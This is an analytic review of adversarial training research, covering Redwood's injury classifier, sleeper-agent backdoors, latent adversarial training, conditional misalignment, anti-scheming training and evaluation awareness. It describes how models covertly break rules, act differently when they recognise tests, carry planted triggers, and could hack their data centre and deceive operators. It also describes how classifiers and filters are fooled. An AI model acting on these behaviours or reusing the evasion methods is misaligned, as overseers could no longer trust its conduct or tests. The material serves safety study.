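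### The time needed to find a failure

The table shows the average time contractors needed per successful attack on the baseline and final classifiers, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Method of attack | Baseline classifier | Final classifier | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the rewriting tool | 13 minutes (12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) | 2 times |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) | 2.2 times |

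The times without the tool come from a smaller experiment and are less certain. The 95% interval for the increase in unaided time runs from 1.5 to 3.5 times. Ziegler and colleagues reported that this time had tripled in the abstract on the website of NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, but in the conference paper itself they reported that it had doubled, from 20 to 44 minutes. A tripling is within the margin of error, but the paper doesn't include a measurement that shows one, so 2.2 times is the better figure.

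The tool sped up the attackers less than the team first believed. After an informal experiment, the team had reported that contractors produced attacks ten times as fast with it. In the timed experiment, they were about 1.5 times as fast against the baseline and 1.7 times as fast against the final classifier. Contractors also found the work much more frustrating without the tool.

In May, Redwood had also compared the tool with random sampling. It estimated that people would have to label about 30,000 ordinary outputs to find one injury that the baseline had let through. This would cost about $10,000, whereas 13 minutes with the tool cost about $8. A reader objected that the comparison was unfair, because contractors who looked for failures on purpose would beat random sampling even without the tool. The later experiment confirmed this, as 20 minutes of unaided work costs about $12 at the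 same rate of pay.

The team also ran each classifier on the attacks that had beaten the others. Classifiers that had trained on more kinds of attack missed fewer of the injuries in these attacks, and the final classifier caught most of the attacks aimed at its predecessors. The attacks that beat the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. The final classifier's remaining weaknesses were therefore mostly old ones that training had failed to remove.

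Successful attacks on the more heavily trained classifiers also tended to describe milder or less certain injuries. In the worst of the ten rated attacks on the baseline, one character tells another to look at his hand and adds that it is his only one. In the worst of the ten on the final classifier, a woman who has just died sees her father smiling at her in the afterlife, which only hints that he had died too. Ziegler and colleagues took this as a sign of greater robustness, but they had rated only what contractors happened to submit. When they used the tool themselves, they found failures with direct, explicit injuries.

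### Failures on ordinary text

Without a filter, 2.4% of the generator's completions contained an injury. The next table shows how the four classifiers performed on the 100,033 test snippets. The last two columns give estimates of how often the whole system would still produce an injury, corrected for prompts that need many attempts.

| Classifier | Threshold | Injuries missed, out of 2,447 | Injurious outputs per 100,000 | 95% confidence interval |
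|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.174% | 2 | 3.0 | 0 to 7.0 |
| Unaided attacks added | 0.208% | 3 | 4.9 | 0 to 10.0 |
| Paraphrases added | 0.174% | 2 | 3.4 | 0 to 8.0 |
| Tool-assisted attacks added | 0.18% | 2 | 2.2 | 0 to 5.6 |

The baseline alone reduced the rate from about 2.4% to 0.003%, a factor of roughly 800, which gave the filtered system four nines of reliability. This baseline used an ordinary classifier with a very strict threshold and no adversarial training. Ziegler and colleagues attributed much of the reliability to the threshold, which they could make so strict only because the quality of the stories barely suffered.

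The test cannot distinguish the final classifier's rate of 0.002% from the baseline's slightly worse rate. Each classifier missed only two or three injuries, so one more or one fewer miss could change the ranking. The intervals reach zero because there were so few misses. The team calculated them by repeatedly resampling its own test data, and about one sample in seven would contain neither of the baseline's two failures.

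A larger test would have been expensive. By a standard calculation, a team would need to label about 1.6 million outputs from each of the two classifiers to have an 80% chance of detecting a failure rate half the baseline's. At Redwood's costs, that comes to about $1 million.

An easier way to get more failures to compare is to loosen the threshold, so that every classifier misses more injuries. The team tried 20 thresholds between 0.01% and 10% and still found no meaningful difference between the four classifiers. This suggests that adversarial training had little effect on performance on ordinary text, and that the small number of failures was not hiding a large effect. It also means that the team could replace about 11% of the ordinary training data with attacks without visibly reducing that performance.

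A reader suggested that future projects choose a task in which wrongly rejecting harmless outputs also matters. Developers then could not rely on an extremely low threshold, so there would be more failures to count. Redwood agreed that this might have been wise but was more interested in finding ways to detect extremely rare failures.

A failure rate of 3 in 100,000 is impressive for a classifier of this size, but over 100 million outputs, a scale Ziegler and colleagues had in mind for deployment, the system would still produce about 3,000 injuries. If each output fails independently at that rate, the chance of at least one injury reaches 50% after about 23,000 outputs.

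### From progress to a shortfall

Redwood's announcement in May described the work as progress towards techniques that might substantially reduce the likelihood of deceptive alignment. A reader asked whether the method had worked. He had hoped robustness would increase by many orders of magnitude, enough that an unaided person could not find a failure. He wrote that several doublings might provide real safety, but that the first was probably much easier than the rest. It would take about thirteen doublings to get from 13 minutes to a working year.

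Redwood replied that it too had hoped for more and had made more progress on attack than on defence. It still considered the classifier quite robust by the standards of machine learning, where most models are trivial to break. It guessed that an unaided person would need at least several hours to find a clear failure in the final classifier, though nobody had tried.

By August, Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing". The team had made some progress against the kinds of attack it had trained on, but probably little against some other kinds.

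In its September retrospective, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Redwood Research acknowledged that failures still turned up in random samples, that adversarial training had not reduced their rate, and that it had not eliminated even highly egregious failures. The team regretted the misleading impression its original announcement had given, and added a note to it saying that the tone had been too positive.

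The retrospective includes a failure found after the paper was published. A team member used the rewriting tool to look for blatant injuries, writing both the prompt and the completion. In the prompt, a couple talk gently about walking in a garden. The completion begins "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly", and ends with the man snapping out a string of words about patrol vehicles and night-time spying. The classifier put the chance of injury at 0.10%, so the completion would have been accepted at any of the four thresholds.

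The odd ending lowered the score. The researcher had gone through it several times, replacing many of the words with whichever substitute reduced the score most. The whole search took about 40 minutes and produced an unmistakable injury, while contractors took an average of 26 minutes to find a failure of any kind. This is only one example, but it shows that the mild attacks in the formal test were a poor guide to the worst failures a determined attacker could find.

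The team also tested the classifier on tool-assisted rewrites that it had not trained on. At a threshold of 50%, far looser than the working threshold of about 0.2%, it classified more than 99% of them as harmless, although most were injurious. The paper reports that 67% of these held-out rewrites were injurious, along with 62% of those in the training set, while Redwood Research puts the training-set figure at 79%. Even if only 67% of the held-out rewrites were injurious, the classifier must have scored at least 98% of those as more likely harmless than not.

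Contractors had originally submitted these passages because an earlier classifier gave them low scores, so low scores from that classifier would be unsurprising. The later classifier was trained on thousands of similar passages with correct labels but still did not identify the injuries with any confidence. It resisted attacks mainly because the threshold was so strict that even a low injury score led to rejection.

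### Why training did not do more

Redwood Research offered several explanations, which it described as informed speculation. One was that the training examples were too mild, because the instructions had steered contractors towards borderline cases. In a typical example, a woman needs several attempts to slit someone's throat, then remarks that her companion had made it look easy the day before. The remark only implies that the companion cut someone else's throat.

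The labelling data support this description. The two people who labelled each test item disagreed on about 0.4% of ordinary snippets and 10.2% of adversarial ones. If people disagree that often about whether a passage contains an injury, some of the classifier's "failures" partly reflect disagreement about what counts as one.

Ziegler told Filan that the definition of injury had been too broad. He wished the team had used a narrow definition to decide what counted as a catastrophe, and a wider one in training to provide a safety margin. The team used the broad definition for both, so it demanded perfect judgement on ambiguous cases and had no margin around the clear ones.

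The classifier missed the exploding eyes, a blatant injury, despite its training on subtle ones. This may be surprising, since a classifier that flags hints of injury should be even more likely to flag explicit statements. The team had not tested whether training on blatant failures would have prevented the miss, and listed this as a question for its next project.

Another explanation was that the team had retrained the classifier too rarely, so many contractors could find a simple tactic and use it repeatedly. If the team had collected text in many small batches and retrained after each one, old tactics would soon have stopped working, and contractors would have had to explore other kinds of text. More frequent retraining seems likely to help, but it may not be enough, since nine rounds of attack and defence still left a Go program open to new versions of the ring attack.

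The team also suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier learning to recognise signs of an attack instead of injuries. Text edited word by word to lower a score often reads strangely, and a classifier can learn to flag strange text without getting any better at detecting injuries in normal text. Such a classifier would take longer to fool with this particular tool but would perform no better on ordinary stories, which is what the team observed. This doesn't prove the explanation, because the ordinary test left almost no room for improvement at the strict threshold, but the similar results at looser thresholds make it more credible.

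The low scores at the 50% boundary are consistent with this, because the classifier needed to learn only a little of the tool-assisted rewrites' style to become harder to fool. Raising a passage's score from 0.1% to 0.3% is enough for the filter to reject it, even though the classifier still rates it as almost certainly harmless. A classifier that fully recognised the style should have scored the rewrites above 50%, since most of them were injurious.

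According to Redwood Research, more rounds of training could also have solved this problem. Once the classifier rejected everything that looked like an attack, contractors would have had to write passages indistinguishable from ordinary stories, and the classifier could then have improved only by detecting the injuries. The team expected the same difficulty with much more powerful AI. If an attack is too weak to fool a model, the model may learn to resist that attack without becoming robust.

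The classifier was also too small to learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples. The team included them three to five times as often in training, on top of the repetition it already used for injuries, so a single passage could appear up to 25 times. This had almost no effect.

Changing the loss function did not help either. The usual loss function, cross-entropy, depends on the logarithm of the score that a classifier gives to the correct answer, so it rewards doubling an injury's score from 1% to 2% as much as doubling it from 50% to 100%. With a filter threshold of 2%, only the first change affects whether the filter catches the injury. The team designed several loss functions that focused on scores near the threshold and penalised missed injuries more heavily, but the resulting classifiers behaved much like the others. These trials were informal, but they suggest that the classifier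 needed more varied examples or more capacity, rather than more weight on the examples it had.

Redwood expected larger models to learn more from each example. It also argued that as models become more expensive to build, developers can afford more adversarial training for the same share of the total cost. But Ziegler and colleagues did not think larger models would fundamentally change the situation, since even the best models in 2022 failed to understand many things that people understand.

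### Catastrophes that require competence

The explanation with the widest implications was that Redwood chose the wrong kind of task. The project aimed to learn how to prevent malign failures, but the classifier's failures were benign, since even a model doing its best could misunderstand a passage. The team could have improved its results with a much larger model, but this would have taught it little about alignment.

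Redwood Research therefore proposed to study what it called competent catastrophes, which only a capable model can cause. Its example was an AI that hacks into the data centre where it runs, feeds its operators false data to make everything seem normal, and then takes power from people. An incompetent model could not do this by accident, and a model competent enough to do it can simply refrain. The team called this one of the core reasons for optimism about alignment.

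Ziegler similarly told Filan that as AI systems become more capable, they should make fewer mistakes from lack of understanding, but problems from a misaligned goal will not necessarily disappear and may become more dangerous. He also argued that the actions a misaligned system could take to cause a catastrophe are a narrow and coherent subset of everything it could do, so it should be easier to draw a wide safety margin around them.

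Redwood suggested two changes that would bring the injury task closer to this:

- **A narrower definition.** Only completions that vividly describe an injury would count, and not ones that merely imply it.
- **A generator instead of a filter.** The team would train the story generator itself to avoid injuries, and would drop the separate classifier.

With both changes, a very weak model would almost never fail, because its text would be too incoherent to describe an injury vividly except by extremely rare chance. A model that does produce such descriptions must have learned something about how people write them, and should be able to use that knowledge to avoid them. A classifier, by contrast, fails precisely when it lacks that knowledge.

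Ziegler did not think a narrower definition of injury would be enough. A generator can still write a vivid injury without any plan or purpose, because injuries are common in adventure stories. He wanted a task in which a catastrophe could happen only if the model acted coherently towards a goal.

The proposal also assumes that a model capable of avoiding a catastrophe will learn to do so if training gives it the right incentives. One reader asked what the right incentives were, and whether Redwood meant that more competent models would be easier to align. But a capable model may also be better at recognising when it is in training, and training may never trigger the behaviour that needs correcting, as in the RSA-2048 example. Redwood's argument makes it more plausible that a safe model exists and is not too hard to represent, but it doesn't show that adversarial training will find one. The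 team said it would be interesting to see whether things worked out so nicely in practice.

### What the failure is evidence of

Some critics of Redwood thought the result was predictable. In 2023 they pointed to almost a decade of failed defences by hundreds or even thousands of machine learning researchers. On a standard benchmark, the best image classifier known at the time still misclassified more than half of the pictures after an attacker had made barely perceptible changes to them. Redwood's problem was harder, since its attackers could write any text they liked. The critics objected less to the choice of problem than to the lack of a new idea for solving it, and thought that reading the literature more thoroughly would have saved time and money.

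This history is good evidence that adversarial training seldom makes a model robust, and Redwood's doubling is consistent with it. The comparison with images is loose, however, because an image classifier has to name the right object, while Redwood's filter could reject a quarter of all completions and still do its job. That freedom helped the filter a lot on ordinary text but much less under attack.

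Redwood Research interpreted its results more narrowly, as evidence that nobody should expect to achieve robustness in challenging settings easily, by which it meant "while making lots of mistakes". But it said it had not demonstrated a negative result, because its own training choices might explain the failure. It thought the project provided little evidence about what a better-executed attempt on a more suitable task might achieve.

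The mistakes it listed were real, and several were easy to avoid, such as rewarding contractors for mild injuries and retraining only once. The critics also blamed execution because they thought Redwood had too few experienced machine learning researchers. But the team identified these causes after the fact and did not repeat the injury experiment with any of them corrected. The project is therefore strong evidence against the hope that a few thousand attacks and a small model can provide a near-guarantee, but only weak evidence against adversarial training in general.

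A third possibility is that the classifier was not capable enough. Quintin Pope, who commented on the retrospective, gave the passage about the exploding eyes to GPT-3, a much larger language model. GPT-3 did not answer reliably when he simply asked whether the passage contained violence or injury, but when he told it to go through the text step by step, it examined each sentence and correctly identified the one in which the man dies. Pope reported that this response was typical, but he had slightly adjusted the wording of his instruction. A more common wording, "Let's think step by step", often produced confused reasoning and sometimes the wrong answer.

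Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, replied that it was unsurprising for a different model to classify the passage correctly, because the researcher had built the passage to defeat one particular model. He said it mattered more how easily someone could find a failure in a given model by attacking it with the same tools.

Pope's test shows that the passage was not inherently difficult and that a model available at the time could have caught it. This supports the team's own view that limited capability caused many of the failures. But Thomas was right that the test does not measure robustness. GPT-3's answer changed when the wording changed slightly, which suggests that an attacker could have found passages that fooled it too. Testing its robustness would have required using GPT-3 as the filter and measuring how long new attacks took. Later filters built on larger models provide a more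 direct test.

### What became of the follow-up work

Redwood did not build an improved injury classifier. When a reader asked why, given that the team had so many ideas for fixing the first one, Redwood answered that it could learn faster from simpler tasks. Redefining injury and switching to training the generator would have meant starting almost from scratch anyway.

In the new tasks, a simple program could check whether an output was catastrophic, so the team no longer had to wait for contractors to label each one. This made the work faster but somewhat less realistic. The model still had to avoid the catastrophe on every possible input. Redwood Research hoped to learn which automatic methods find failures in language models, whether training on weak attacks protects against strong ones, how often a model needs retraining, and whether any simple form of relaxed adversarial training works.

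Ziegler told Filan that Redwood's interpretability team had examined a few small models after adversarial training, and that its findings had inspired some successful attacks. Christiano had hoped interpretability tools would help an adversary in this way, but Ziegler described the results as very preliminary.

The critics who wrote in 2023 believed that Redwood had largely abandoned its adversarial training project by then. Redwood's website listed six research projects at the time, and only the injury classifier was about adversarial training. The critics also reported that Redwood had never written up a significant part of its research, so the team may have learned more from the simpler tasks than it published.

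## Training against behaviour that appears only under hidden conditions

Redwood's classifier let injuries through by mistake, but a deceptively aligned model would misbehave on purpose, under a condition that its developers might never reproduce. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether training can remove conditional behaviour, often planting the behaviour themselves so that they could check whether training had removed it. Ordinary testing can't show whether the behaviour is gone, because a model that has lost it entirely gives the same results as one that has lost only the instances testers know how to trigger.

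### Sleeper agents

A backdoor, or trojan, is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. To plant one, researchers train a model on examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted response, mixed with normal examples without the trigger. In the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and his co-authors built a model that behaved harmfully when its prompt indicated that the year was 2024. The model was a working example of the conditional defection Hubinger had described in 2019.

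Adversarial training often failed to remove this backdoor and could even strengthen it, according to *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024). One possible reason is that an adversary who doesn't know the trigger finds near misses, such as a prompt that mentions 2024 only as the setting of a novel. When training penalises the harmful response to that prompt, the model can adapt by dropping the behaviour altogether or by restricting it to a more exact trigger. Either change improves the test results, but the second leaves the backdoor working and makes it harder to find.

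Near misses can't be the whole explanation. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) planted eight keyword triggers in the openly available 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2. They poisoned 25 training examples for each trigger so that the keyword produced a nonsensical string. They then trained the model on 10,000 desirable examples that contained no triggers. With some settings, this training made the triggers more firmly established, even when the team perturbed the model's activations with random noise instead of an adversary.

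How long a backdoor lasts also depends on the length of its trigger. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments on Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo in which short triggers became nearly useless after one round of renewed safety training, while longer ones kept working after several. With a short trigger, the model's intermediate activations still mostly reflect the accompanying harmful request, so safety training on harmful requests also overwrites the backdoor. The longer triggers may not occur in natural text.

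A planted backdoor is an imperfect stand-in for deceptive alignment because its makers train it in directly with many examples. A deceptive model would have to develop its hidden behaviour during training that wasn't designed to produce it. That behaviour might be weaker, since no examples had reinforced it, but it might also be more resilient, since a model with a goal could adapt to new circumstances, unlike one that only reacts to a keyword. *Sleeper Agents* is good evidence that standard safety training doesn't automatically remove a conditional behaviour, but it provides little evidence about how often one would arise.

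### Attacking activations instead of inputs

Christiano had suggested letting the adversary alter a model's internal computation, so that it would not need to find the triggering input. Latent adversarial training puts this into practice. Call the first part of the network f, which turns an input into activations, and the rest g, which turns activations into an output. The target that Casper and colleagues used is then:

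minimise over θ: Σ max L( g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ ), where each δᵢ has size at most ε

As before, θ stands for the model's parameters and L for the loss. The other symbols have these meanings:

- xᵢ is a training input and yᵢ is the desired output for it.
- δᵢ (delta) is the change the adversary makes to the activations for that input. The "max" is over all permitted changes.
- ε (epsilon) is the limit on the size of the change.
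- Σ adds up the losses over the training examples.

Ordinary adversarial training uses the same formula, except that the adversary adds its change to the input xᵢ. In both cases, the adversary repeatedly adjusts the change in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and brings it back within the limit whenever it exceeds it. The developers then train the model to give the right output despite the change.

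A very simplified example shows the advantage of changing activations instead of searching inputs. Suppose one activation is 0 on every ordinary input and 1 when the trigger is present, and the model misbehaves whenever the activation exceeds 0.5. An adversary that searches inputs has to find the trigger, which is infeasible if the trigger is the factors of RSA-2048. If the adversary can instead raise the activation by 0.6, it can cause the misbehaviour on any input, and training can then correct it. Casper and colleagues hoped that real networks would be similar enough for this to work, because their later layers represent concepts in a more compressed and abstract form than raw text or pixels do.

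The example also shows why the limit matters. If the adversary can change the activation by only 0.3, it never crosses the threshold, and training does not remove the backdoor. If the limit is too large, the adversary can produce a network state that no real input would, and the model may have no sensible way to respond. An adversary that works close to the final layer can produce the bad output directly. Casper and colleagues found that the method was sensitive to the choice of layer, and that they had no principled way to choose the size of the change.

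In principle, the maximum in this formula could give a worst-case guarantee. If every input in the set S produced activations within ε of those for some training example with the same correct output, then a low maximum loss around every training example would mean a low loss on all of S. But nobody can check that condition for unseen inputs. The adversary's step-by-step search, like any adversarial search, may also miss the true maximum.

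Unlike a pseudo-input, a change to the activations has no description that an overseer can judge and no estimate of its probability, so developers may be training the model against a situation that cannot arise. But they don't need an overseer that understands the model, which was the part of Hubinger's proposal that nobody knew how to build.

An early worry was that this training might teach a model to scramble its internal representations so that an adversary could not use them. A model that was already deceptive might do this deliberately if it could influence its own training. Researchers who favoured the method therefore wanted to apply it from the beginning, while any switch between good and bad behaviour was still simple enough to find.

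### Results on planted triggers

Casper and colleagues compared latent attacks with ordinary adversarial training on images, injury classification and text generation. They planted eight triggers in an image classifier, of which four were small patches pasted onto pictures and four were natural features that already occurred in some pictures. They trained many versions with different limits on the attacks, plotted accuracy on clean images against accuracy on triggered ones, and measured the area under the best trade-offs each method achieved. Latent attacks improved this area by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did for the patches, but by only 1.5% more for the natural features. A hidden condition such as a date or a kind of situation seems closer to a natural feature than to a patch, so the smaller figure may be more relevant.

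The test on injury classification used Redwood's data and DeBERTa V3, the language model Redwood had built its classifier from. The team planted eight triggers, each a single mislabelled passage repeated 250 times. Training against latent attacks, the method that seemed to suit Redwood's problem best, did only about 1% better than training against attacks on the numerical representations of the input words, both at removing these triggers and at resisting the attacks that Redwood's contractors had written.

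For text generation, training with latent attacks removed the keyword triggers better than ordinary adversarial training when the team used one collection of conversations, but worse when it used another with the same triggers. The experiment with the second collection was the team's only one in which ordinary adversarial training was broadly better.

Later in 2024, Sheshadri and colleagues gave the adversary a specific aim, which was to find the change to the activations that makes a chosen harmful response most likely. They trained the model to give a harmless response despite that change. Developers using this method need some idea of what the bad behaviour looks like, but they still don't need to know what triggers it.

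Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on five models in which other researchers had planted backdoors. Each model gave safe answers until the prompt contained a secret keyword, and then helped with harmful requests. The team first tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that trains a model to prefer the better of two responses, and then DPO with latent attacks at four layers. The training data was a separate collection of harmful text and included no examples of the backdoored behaviour. Another model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. The table shows the scores for three of the five models.

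| Trigger | Before training, with trigger | After DPO, with trigger | After DPO and latent attacks, with trigger | After DPO and latent attacks, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

DPO alone left the score negative in all five models. Adding latent attacks improved it greatly and reduced ordinary performance only slightly. Scores on a broad test of knowledge fell by less than one percentage point compared with DPO alone. Sheshadri and colleagues suggested that the method solved the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*.

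That seems too strong. In all three rows, the trigger still makes the answers less safe, and "ILoveAppleJuice" lowers the score by almost four points. An average score also doesn't measure how often the model still gives a dangerous answer. The triggers were fixed keywords, whereas the sleeper agent responded to any sign of the year, and all the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. The experiment does show that developers can greatly weaken a backdoor without finding its trigger, which many people had doubted after *Sleeper Agents*.

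Sheshadri and colleagues ran another experiment that bears on whether the training removes a behaviour or only suppresses it. They trained models to forget hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security, then retrained them up to 20 times on the same two examples of it. On average, retraining recovered 74.7% of the lost performance in models that had been trained to forget without latent attacks and 59.9% in those trained with them, so much of the knowledge had evidently stayed in the network.

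### What later work found

Later studies of latent adversarial training have mostly tested it against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. These studies provide only indirect evidence about planted triggers, but they help show how the method changes a model.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) examines the pattern of activations that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones in Llama 2. An attacker with access to the network can erase this pattern, and the model then stops refusing most harmful requests. Latent adversarial training made the pattern more concentrated, with two components accounting for about 74% of the variation. The researchers had expected the training to spread the pattern out and make it harder to erase.

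When the researchers erased each model's own version of the pattern, the model with latent training refused 16.9% of harmful requests and the original refused 20.4%, with overlapping error ranges. A model trained against attacks on its input representations refused clearly more, at 38.1%. The pattern taken from the latent-trained model was also the most effective for attacking all three models. This doesn't contradict Casper and colleagues, who never claimed to protect against attackers who can alter the network's internals, but it suggests that latent training reorganises a weakness more than it removes one.

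Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* that the adversary has been too narrow. It usually produces one kind of harmful answer, such as direct compliance, while real jailbreaks also use role play, computer code and other languages. In their tests on Llama 3, the version developed by Sheshadri and colleagues lowered the average score for harmful compliance from 29.8 to 4.5 against an attack that appends optimised strings of characters, but only from 22.3 to 19.2 against an attack that disguises requests as code.

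Their own method searches for many changes at once. For each change k, it measures c(k), the average effect on a deeper layer over a batch of harmful requests. It then maximises the nuclear norm of the table of these effects, which is higher when the effects are large and different from one another. Two effects of length 1 give a nuclear norm of 2 if they point in perpendicular directions, but only about 1.4 if they are identical. With this method, the score against the code attack fell to 8.3. In a test on another model, 64 varied changes gave as much protection as 512, so variety seems to matter more than quantity. Redwood had suspected a similar problem with its contractors, who could keep reusing one simple tactic.

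Latent training also appears to cause more refusals of harmless requests in this study than in the earlier one. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that their Llama 3 model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests. Chen and colleagues used harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and the share that Llama 3 refused rose from 10% to 38% after training with the earlier method and to 19.5% after training with their own. They were comparing their method with a competitor's, but the difference between the two tests is large enough to suggest that testing with easy requests misses much of the increase in refusals. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their adversary explores only a limited number of simple changes close to the model's normal activations.

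Other researchers have developed ways to remove backdoors directly. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) tested one such method, Locphylax, which does not require developers to know the trigger. The test used triggers made of a word, a sentence and a paragraph. On three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the triggers still worked between 2.9% and 5.9% of the time on average afterwards. That is a large improvement, but someone who knows the trigger can keep trying. At a rate of 2.9%, 24 attempts give about an even chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent.

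Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, reduced the success rate to zero for some backdoors that insert malicious code, with little change to the model's other behaviour. Their method edits the network's weights to remove the direction associated with the trigger, so developers have to identify the trigger first, which is the harder half of the problem posed in *Sleeper Agents*.

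### Conditional behaviour that nobody planted

More recent experiments have produced hidden conditions without planting a backdoor. They build on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Developers can try to correct this by also training it on good examples, either mixed with the bad ones or afterwards.

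In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that both remedies can hide the problem. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful, harmless conversation. On standard questions, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. The rate rose to 22.3% when it was instructed to format its answers as text in the programming language Python, which resembles the insecure code. In another experiment, the bad examples were recipes for poisonous fish dishes. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was on a fishing trip instead.

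The team also trained GPT-4o first on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 good examples. The resulting model rarely gave misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the Python instruction, it gave them 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often. The team asked eight questions 100 times each and repeated the training three times, so 0.41% is only about ten answers. The ratio is therefore uncertain, but the misaligned answers were concentrated in two of the eight questions, which random errors would not explain well.

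A third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem expected, so that the model does not adopt it more generally. The behaviour often disappeared from standard tests, but the instruction could bring it back, as could harmless instructions with similar wording and, in some models, an instruction with the opposite meaning. Dubiński and colleagues add that an earlier team found context-dependent misalignment after training with human feedback, a method closer to the one commercial developers use.

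These results partly answer the objection that planted backdoors are artificial. In the experiments with insecure code, nobody chose the trigger. The model learned to associate bad behaviour with features of the bad data, and learned from the good examples to behave well elsewhere. Nothing suggests that it was waiting for an opportunity to misbehave, so this is not deceptive alignment. The trigger should be easier to find than the factors of RSA-2048, since developers can search their training data for likely triggers, but that is much harder if they do not know which of many millions of examples were bad. The remedies still usually made misbehaviour rarer, even when the trigger was present.

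### Training against covert actions

Some developers have tried to train against deception more directly. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published a study of training meant to reduce scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers did not intend. They measured how often models took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, in situations designed to elicit them. The rate usually quoted for o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, fell from about 13% before training to 0.4% afterwards.

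If those figures are right, training made covert actions about 32 times rarer, a much larger change than Redwood achieved. But if runs are independent, a 0.4% rate still gives a more than 50% chance of at least one covert action in 173 runs, and a 98% chance in 1,000. A million runs would contain about 4,000 covert actions, compared with 130,000 before training.

These are runs in which the model has an incentive to act covertly, which is probably rarer in ordinary use. If one task in 1,000 provides such an incentive, 100 million tasks would include 100,000 of them and, at a rate of about 0.4%, about 400 covert actions. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a covert action could do. If the worst that can happen is a false report about a test, developers can find many of the 400 and retrain the model. If one covert action could disable the monitoring that would reveal the rest,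 even a far lower rate might be too high. The average could also hide a small group of situations in which the model acts covertly nearly every time.

### When the model recognises the test

The figure of 0.4% may also be too low because the model sometimes recognised that it was being tested. Let a be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test. The measured rate is then:

measured rate = a × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it does not)

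In an extreme case with invented numbers, a model never acts covertly when it recognises a test, and acts covertly 20% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 35% of tests before training, the measured rate is 0.65 × 20%, or 13%. If training teaches it to recognise 98% of tests, the measured rate falls to 0.02 × 20%, or 0.4%. This improvement matches the one reported for o3, but the model's behaviour outside tests hasn't changed. Nothing suggests that this is what happened to o3. The truth is probably somewhere between this case and a wholly genuine improvement, but the measured rates alone are not enough to determine where.

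Estimating a by counting how often models mention being tested can miss a great deal, as Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. They studied six openly available models with between 7 and 49 billion parameters, and built a probe, a simple measurement on the activations, to distinguish test questions from messages from real users. Given one of each, the probe at the best layer ranked them correctly more than 70% of the time in every model, compared with 50% for random guessing. Yet a separate model that read the answers found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of them.

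For individual prompts, the probe's score was only weakly related to what the model said. But when the researchers pushed the activations towards the "test" side, most of the models they tried mentioned being tested more often. The internal signal can therefore influence behaviour, though the experiment measured what the models wrote about tests, not whether they behaved better in them. The test questions also differed from real messages in subject and style, so some of what the probe detected may not have been awareness in any strong sense.

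Researchers often cannot even count how many times a model mentions being tested. *Propensity Inference* (2026), a study of what influences model behaviour, had to leave many models out of its count because their developers provided only summaries of the models' reasoning or none at all. When the reasoning is available, frequent mentions can undermine the test. Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model had mentioned being tested so often.

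More realistic tests would help, but only up to a point. The UK's AI Security Institute compares its tests with records of real use and asks models to tell them apart. Its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) warns that some awareness of being tested may be unavoidable, because many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives to these models. A model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone. This is the difficulty Carlsmith described, because developers cannot safely put models in the real situations that matter most.

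A model may also behave differently in tests without any strategy, because it has learned habits that suit the style of test questions and fails to apply them elsewhere, as in the experiments with insecure code. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues formally that behaviour within a set of tests cannot show whether a model has these fragile habits or is deliberately behaving well to pass. The two problems need different remedies, since more varied training might correct fragile habits but could teach a strategic model to recognise more kinds of test.

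## Constitutional Classifiers, a safety filter in commercial use

Testing a system against outside attackers is easier than testing a model for hidden intentions, because a developer can pay people to attack the system. Anthropic has done this on a large scale with Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to stop its language model Claude from giving out information that would help someone build weapons of mass destruction. They do much the same job as Redwood's injury filter, but they have to hold up against people who want the forbidden text, and they run in a product whose customers notice wrong refusals.

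### How the filter works

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The list for chemical weapons permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. The team turned the list into a filter in four steps:

1. A language model with no training to refuse harmful requests writes requests in every category, along with harmless and harmful answers.
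2. Other programs reword and translate these examples, and put some of them into the form of known jailbreaks.
3. A language model invents further attacks, which also become training data.
4. The developers train two language models as classifiers on all of this, adding ordinary harmless text to reduce false alarms.

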